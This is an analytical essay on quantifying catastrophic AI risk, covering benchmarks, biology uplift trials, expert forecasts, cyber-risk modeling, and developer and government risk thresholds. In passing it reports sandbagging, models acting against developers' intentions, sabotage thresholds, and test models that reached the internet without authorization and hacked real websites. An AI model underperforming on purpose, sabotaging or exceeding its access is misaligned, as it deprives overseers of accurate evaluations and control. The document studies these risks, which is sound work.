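The cheapest measure of an AI model's capability is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) favours benchmarks because testers can run them automatically on any model, whereas studies with human participants are expensive and cover only the models they used. Some scores are already very high. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

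A high benchmark score does not mean that people can use the model to do harm. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory and argue that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built around charts and images from published papers may also miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. How closely scores track laboratory ability is still a research question, and a project was funded in October 2026 to study it (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

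Benchmarks also cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one once both solve nearly every task. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, the scores of leading models rose from about 20% to about 60% during 2025. Particle monitors, by contrast, can distinguish higher from lower pollution at any concentration people breathe.

Another candidate is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. This measure has a real unit, hours, and no ceiling. Cybench includes a version of it, the time the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these times to rank the exercises, but treats them as a noisy guide to difficulty because some tasks take a long time only because they are tedious. Task length is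 also a poor indicator of which harms a model makes easier. A model might complete a week's programming and still be no help with a short but essential step in a laboratory. An uncertainty factor would not work on hours either, because there is no reason to think that a model limited to tasks a tenth as long would do a tenth of the harm.

The number of people who can use a capability once safeguards are in place is closer to what epidemiologists call exposure. A dangerous model that only its developer can use gives no help to outside criminals. But almost all users of a public model mean no harm, and nobody knows how many would misuse it. The number of users is also irrelevant to some forms of loss of control, because they don't require a malicious user.

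It is also hard to know who can still access a capability once safeguards are in place. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Malicious users can also combine several models. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that models that are safe alone may be dangerous together, so a separate count for each model could miss the risk.

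These are not measures of harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* treats capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, not as its result. Researchers have therefore tried to measure uplift, which is how much using AI increases a person's ability to complete a task or cause harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the term does not specify the design, the quantity measured or the direction of the effect. A claim of "fourfold uplift" means little without the task and the comparison group.

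### Trials with novices in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial held in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received training, and the AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

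Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no benefit from AI, but nine successes were too few to rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters.

The results for partial progress were slightly more favorable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people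 had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' belief that AI had helped them declined during the trial.

One explanation is that novices cannot learn hands-on skills from a chatbot. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offers another. This reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND looked at one task that began with participants choosing materials on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) completed the task. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use the right materials and method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

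The AI models had often given bad advice about this choice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41% may overstate the participants' manual skills, since people who chose correctly were perhaps more able in general. Even so, the reanalysis weakens the case that lack of manual skill will keep protecting the public as models improve.

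On tasks that people can do entirely at a computer, AI already made a large difference in 2025. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices could have gotten more out of the models.

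This study is weaker than the laboratory trial in some ways. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so assignment was only partly random. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few participants found test questions posted online. These flaws could explain some of the fourfold difference but probably not all of it.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-release test of an Amazon model. Non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without the model, and specialists graded them without knowing which group had written them. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. An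 earlier RAND study of biological attack plans, which had only 15 teams and used models from 2023, found no significant difference.

Making a working weapon takes much more than a good plan or correct answers on a test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through the recovery of a live, dangerous virus. That finding concerns the quality of the guidance, and a trial would be needed to find out whether novices can follow it.

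The trials so far also mostly concern novices, but a trained biologist who gets a little help may be more dangerous than a beginner who gets a lot. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for new trials that measure how much AI helps people who already have expertise, and says some of the necessary trials will probably be much harder to design and run.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

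Researchers can't run a trial on an epidemic, so they have asked experts how likely one is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. That increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 more deaths a year on average, though almost every year would have no such epidemic.

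Those experts had to guess how far success on a test would carry over to the real world. The same institute later tested how accurate such guesses are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the 153-person laboratory trial. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but need not know any biology, were closest at 16%.

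The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. This 200-fold range makes the estimate far less precise than the WHO's estimate for fine particles.

When the forecasters learned that AI had not significantly helped the novices, their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again did not change theirs. This is not unreasonable, because the question included laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about either. But if the best available trial hardly changes the estimate, the estimate must depend mostly on other things, for which there is even less evidence.

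Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a later trial found higher success rates:

| Assumed success rate in a later trial | Median chance of a major outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% with AI, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

This is about as close as anyone has come to an exposure-response function for AI and biological risk. The line is almost straight, and each extra percentage point of success in the laboratory adds about 0.02 percentage points to the yearly risk. A regulator could in principle use it as the WHO uses its curve for fine particles. But it is based on what people think would follow from a trial that nobody has run, while the WHO's curve is based on actual deaths.

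The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial with 2026 models to find a 7% success rate in the AI group, rising to 11% by 2030. Those figures look low if Rodriguez and colleagues are right about how much the advice has improved.

### Cyber attacks that used AI

Cyber attacks happen every day, and some already use AI, so the evidence ought to be much better. Murray, Quarks and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber crime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but it is hard to find out how much of that damage would not have happened without AI.

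According to Murray and colleagues, *A framework for evaluating emerging cyberattack capabilities of AI* (2025) uses more than 12,000 real incidents that involved AI to identify typical attacks. Its researchers then asked experts which steps take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. This helps decide which defences to strengthen first, but it does not give the number of additional attacks or the additional losses.

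A count of incidents cannot supply those figures either, because a criminal who uses AI to write a fraudulent email might have written it without AI. Researchers would need to compare the number of attacks with the number that would have occurred without AI, which is difficult because both AI and attack methods keep changing.

Air pollution researchers can compare cities that have different air in the same year. AI researchers have no equivalent of a clean city, because criminals almost everywhere can use a new public model within days of its release. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents currently too scarce to support robust quantitative analysis. Past incidents also may not indicate what newer models will do.

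### A six-step model of the risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues propose to fill this gap by splitting the risk into parts that experts can estimate separately. Their method has six steps, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues apply to cyber attacks in a companion paper.

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives as many as 560 possibilities. The researchers selected nine, from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states.

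2. Divide each scenario into factors. The expected damage per year is the number of attackers × the attempts each makes in a year × the chance that an attempt succeeds × the damage from each success. The researchers divide the chance of success further into the stages of an attack, each conditional on the one before.

3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the damage without AI, from past attack rates and case studies. An expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether such reviews work, the researchers gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified, and he objected to all three.

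4. Choose indicators of AI ability. The researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software weaknesses. Neither tests a model's skill at deceiving people, which matters a great deal for fraudulent emails.

5. Ask experts to map test results onto the factors. A typical question is how likely an attack would be to succeed if a certain task were the hardest one that the attackers' AI could do. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them.

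6. Run a simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from one expert's estimates, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by a fifth each, and the damage per success by a tenth, the total rises to $95 million, so several modest effects can nearly double the harm. Errors multiply in the same way. If all four factors are twice as high as the experts think, the total will be 16 times their estimate.

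### What the model found for cyber attacks

With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

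These results come mainly from simulated experts. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who took part assessed only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack in which criminals block a company's access to its data and demand payment. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

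In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the human and simulated results for the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with one another. Their average damage estimate was above the middle half of the simulated outcomes because a few very high values pulled it up. In almost all scenarios, the range of estimates widened as the researchers assumed more capable AI.

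In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell when attackers had AI. The simulated experts predicted that the AI of the time would hinder attackers who were already skilled. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers an average dominated by a few very large losses, so some of the apparent decrease comes from the method.

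Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The ranges are wide but probably still too narrow, because they cover the experts' uncertainty about average damage and not the rare attack that is far worse than average. The model also leaves out some connections between factors. For example, it doesn't account for the additional criminals who would presumably attempt attacks if success became more likely.

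The model is still useful because anyone who disagrees with it can point to the estimate they dispute. Its predictions can also be tested. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and attacks don't rise that much, the estimates need to change.

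### Why the evidence goes out of date

Old studies of fine particles remain useful because lungs and particles change little, but a trial of AI tests models that developers will soon replace. The laboratory trial began in June 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. By that November, Rodriguez and colleagues had shown that newer models avoided several of the errors that had held participants back.

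GovAI says that rigorous long trials do not fit commercial release schedules and proposes running them separately, ideally every six months, as a check on benchmarks. It also cautions that nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real effects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker may lack, but an attacker could take much longer than eight weeks and might be more determined than a volunteer.

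Expert estimates have the same problem, because the experts rely on the same few studies. The 77 forecasters' answers moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. People who read the same evidence and compare answers tend to converge whether or not they are right, so this does not show that the forecasts became more accurate. The agreement between the two forecasting studies on 0.3% is also weak confirmation, because the same institute ran both and asked nearly the same question, and the experts had almost no past cases on which to base independent views.

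Tests may also underestimate what a model can do. Testers may not know how to get the best out of it, as happened with the novices who scored lower than the models they were using. A model might also deliberately perform worse in a test than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that underestimating a model's abilities would make the estimates in every scenario too low. Adding more scenarios or experts would not correct this error.

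### Frequent harms and events nobody has observed

For harms that happen often, regulators can improve rough estimates over time. If a model predicts that ransomware losses will double within a year, insurers and security companies can check whether they did, though they may not be able to prove that AI was the cause. The first estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, but errors that large would soon show. Current evidence can therefore support estimates of how AI changes the amount of cyber crime, provided that regulators treat the figures as provisional and keep collecting data.

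This kind of correction does not work for catastrophes. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on how frequent they can be, but the bound is loose. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is constant, 30 years without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 10%. Highly capable AI models have existed for a much shorter time, and three years without a catastrophe would rule out only a yearly chance above 63%.

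Further observation will not soon establish the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 97% chance that the next ten years will pass without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so ten years without one would hardly help a regulator decide between the two figures. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout.

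## The limits frontier AI developers and regulators use now

Developers cannot wait 1,000 years for evidence, so they use limits they wrote themselves to decide whether to release models. Most of these limits are capability thresholds. EU rules and a Californian law now press the largest developers to explain how they judge catastrophic risk, but both let each company decide what level of risk is acceptable.

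### What crossing a threshold triggers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI systems that improve themselves, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI promises to have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

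OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk tolerance level also needs a probability, which the framework doesn't give.

The Critical threshold has already affected at least one release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

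The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers harmful manipulation of people. The company runs tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds. If a model does reach one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before release. Google DeepMind does not give a number for the level of risk it considers acceptable.

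### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's policy is the best documented. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 others have since adopted similar frameworks. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every developer should do.

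| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters that block dangerous requests | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
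| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Extend the protections to more uses and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires much tighter security |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
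| Automating AI research or greatly accelerating it | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and test the models' behaviour | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, malicious staff and the AI models |

A model reaches the second threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use it to develop and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

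The recommendations are much vaguer about how much risk is tolerable. A developer must show that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not say whether an increase of 1% or 50% would be significant. Earlier versions listed specific controls for some capability levels. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks for a convincing argument instead. It concedes that developers may disagree about which arguments are convincing.

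Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attacks, although the evidence of harm is better for them than for any other item on the list. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyber attacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

### Why Anthropic gave up its implied pause

Until 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). This stronger promise implied that the company would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

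In February 2026, version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that stops may lose its influence while less careful ones continue.

Suppose five developers each create a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. If one stops, the combined risk falls from about 5% to about 4%. But if its customers move to competitors with weaker safeguards, the combined risk will fall less, and could even rise. Anthropic also believes that it makes other developers safer through its research and example, and that it would lose this influence if it fell behind.

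This argument depends on the company being more careful than its competitors and on its presence improving their behaviour. Both could be true of Anthropic, but every developer has an incentive to believe the same about itself. If all five reason this way, none of them stops, and the risk stays at 5% even if each would prefer a joint pause.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had expected its thresholds to create agreement about when models become dangerous, but found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported had not settled the question. Some future safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had described security against the most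 capable states as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund point out that the old promise also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered costly safeguards or a pause. Removing that penalty gives the company less reason to avoid an honest declaration, but it also makes the declaration less useful to anyone who wants a dangerous model held back.

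### How much the change weakened the policy

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments were already conditional in principle before version 3.0, which they note did not lower any existing protection.

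They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more attention than admitting high risk in a report and defending the release anyway. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. But on balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

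Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is harsher and finds no hard commitments in the new policy at all. That is slightly too strong, because Anthropic does still promise to delay development in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then show that catastrophic risk is contained before it continues.
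- Every competitor with such a model can show that its risk is contained. Anthropic must then match their overall level of protection.

Neither rule applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says this has not happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. The company could still choose to pause in such a race, but the policy does not require it to. The limits are therefore weakest in the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite them, which is also one of the more dangerous for the public.

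### A threshold that was hard to define

The threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult it is to turn a worrying capability into a test. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI is plausibly the main reason that the pace of progress has doubled and further acceleration is likely.

Doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. If a normal year's gains in computing power and algorithms multiply to a ninefold improvement, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace.

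Anthropic added that distinction in April 2026 after readers found the February wording ambiguous, and it revised the threshold again in July. Under the July wording, a large speedup in research from AI tools would not cross the threshold if other sources of progress declined enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic chose this wording because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable aim, but the change also excluded a case in which AI already does much of the work.

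Anthropic published five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and the company publishes a record of the changes. This process meets the basic requirement for a revisable limit, but it does not stop the company from redefining a threshold as its models approach it. Mowshowitz expects developers to do so whenever a technical breach seems harmless to them.

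In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which is near the middle of that range, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed it.

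Five days later, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). According to a document released the day before the filing, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the document concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

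Crossing the threshold calls for the measures in the table and may trigger an outside review or one of the conditional delays, but it does not automatically require Anthropic to stop. Even so, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company's chief executive still rejects a general halt to AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince it.

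### What the Risk Reports conclude

Since February, Anthropic has also had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each report. Weighing risks against benefits in this way resembles the cost-benefit approach to acceptable risk, but Anthropic does not have to quantify either.

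Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assessed the risk that a new model might act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low" in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

The argument behind the new rating has a clear structure. Anthropic divides the danger into problems it knows about, unknown problems that would show up in many situations, and unknown problems that appear only in particular ones. For each of these, the expected harm is:

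probability that the problem exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This has the same form as the models of cyber attacks, but Anthropic fills it in with words such as "unlikely" and "low". Mowshowitz points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and he would lean towards "medium". A reader cannot tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means that the risk rose by half or by a factor of ten, and cannot add the ratings or compare them with a limit.

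Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating for misalignment risk, but chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. In one set of tests, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. Raising the rating because of uncertainty is sensible, and errs toward caution as a toxicologist's uncertainty factor does.

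The August report also corrected Anthropic's February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had discovered that, over eleven months, 133 million contractor conversations with its models ran without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off, and no test of the model's capabilities would have revealed the error.

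The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less confidence. Axios reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements between models. A newer test uses technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, and the company's most capable internal model diagnosed 62.8% of them. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff.

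### Outside checks on the reports

In its May review of the automated research section of the February report, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Much of that evidence came from a small staff survey, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR criticized the reasoning but did not show that the risk was high.

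The reviewers depend on the company for access. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR had much greater access for its November study of research speed, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers advance faster.

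These redactions may be justified, but they leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Critics can recalculate the WHO's value for fine particles from published studies, but they have to trust someone who has seen the evidence for Anthropic's rating.

Anthropic requires a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and omits important information. Anthropic can commission reviews in other cases, as it did with METR, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one.

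### The EU's rule on acceptable risk

The European Union has come closest to making acceptable risk a condition of release. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale attacks and loss of control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer defines risk tiers for each systemic risk and explains how it will use them to decide what is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a developer may add estimates of risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached, so that the developer has to plan for a more dangerous model. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer can define another criterion.

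For biological weapons, a developer might define one capability tier as answering a novice's questions about standard laboratory methods and the next as guiding the novice through a whole procedure. It could accept the first tier with ordinary safeguards and the second only if very few people could get around its filters. The developer chooses the tests, the cut-off scores and the meaning of "very few".

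The Code also requires a safety margin to account for weak tests and safeguards that may fail. The margin has the same purpose as an uncertainty factor in toxicology, but the Code does not set its size. One company could stop when its model's test score is 90% of the way to a tier and another at 60%, and both could claim to have left a margin.

Measure 4.2 of the Code allows a developer to proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must act before continuing, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. Anthropic removed this principle from its own policy in February but must still follow it as a signatory to the Code. Under the Code, Anthropic also decides which risks are acceptable.

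The European Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a developer to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to breaches of the Act, so the Commission could challenge a company that had defined no tiers or ignored its own. It would find it harder to show that a tier was too lax, because neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure to compare it with.

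### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with a very large amount of computing power and places its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

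That definition sets how severe the harm must be but not how probable a company may let it be, so a developer could comply with a strict threshold or a loose one. However, the developer must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes a similar approach to California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have allowed a court to judge the level of risk. The amended law concentrates instead on whether developers publish their methods, follow them and report incidents.

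Laws that enforce a company's own promises give it a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz wonders whether Anthropic softened its policy to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Anthropic gives other reasons and keeps a separate document for its legal duties, which makes this explanation less likely. But the incentive applies to every developer, and a legal minimum standard would reduce it.

### How independent researchers scored the frameworks

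In December 2025, independent researchers scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

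Almost no company had set a numerical risk tolerance or said which capabilities would make it pause development. Many used phrases such as "may consider" to reserve wide discretion over their most important decisions. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%.

These figures measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A careless company that copied the right paragraphs could outscore a cautious one whose document was vague. Companies also score higher for setting numerical limits, which some developers would consider meaningless when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Still, companies could have met many of the other criteria without any new science. The scores predate Anthropic's February rewrite, which removed an implied limit but added regular reports on risk.

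### Marginal risk and the shifting baseline

Several companies allow themselves to judge a model partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and conclude that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's policy also allows marginal-risk arguments, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any Risk Report in which such an argument plays a major role.

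There is a good case for this approach, because a company deciding on a single release should care about the difference its decision makes. If anyone can download a model that already gives a criminal nine tenths of the help a new model would, withholding the new one prevents only the last tenth. It also denies the new model to doctors and people who defend computer systems.

But small increases add up when the baseline moves with each release, and percentage increases also compound. Suppose that five releases in a row each add 10% to the risk of the one before:

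1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.61

The total risk has risen by about 61%, although no release added more than 10%. After eight releases it would have more than doubled. Competition speeds this up. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each measures its new model against the other's latest, the risk can double after only four releases each, even though both companies have followed a 10% rule.

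Imprecise tests make the problem worse, because if a company cannot detect an increase of less than 10%, each of the five models will appear to add no risk. The least careful developer also influences everyone else's limits, since releasing a dangerous model without safeguards raises the baseline for the whole industry.

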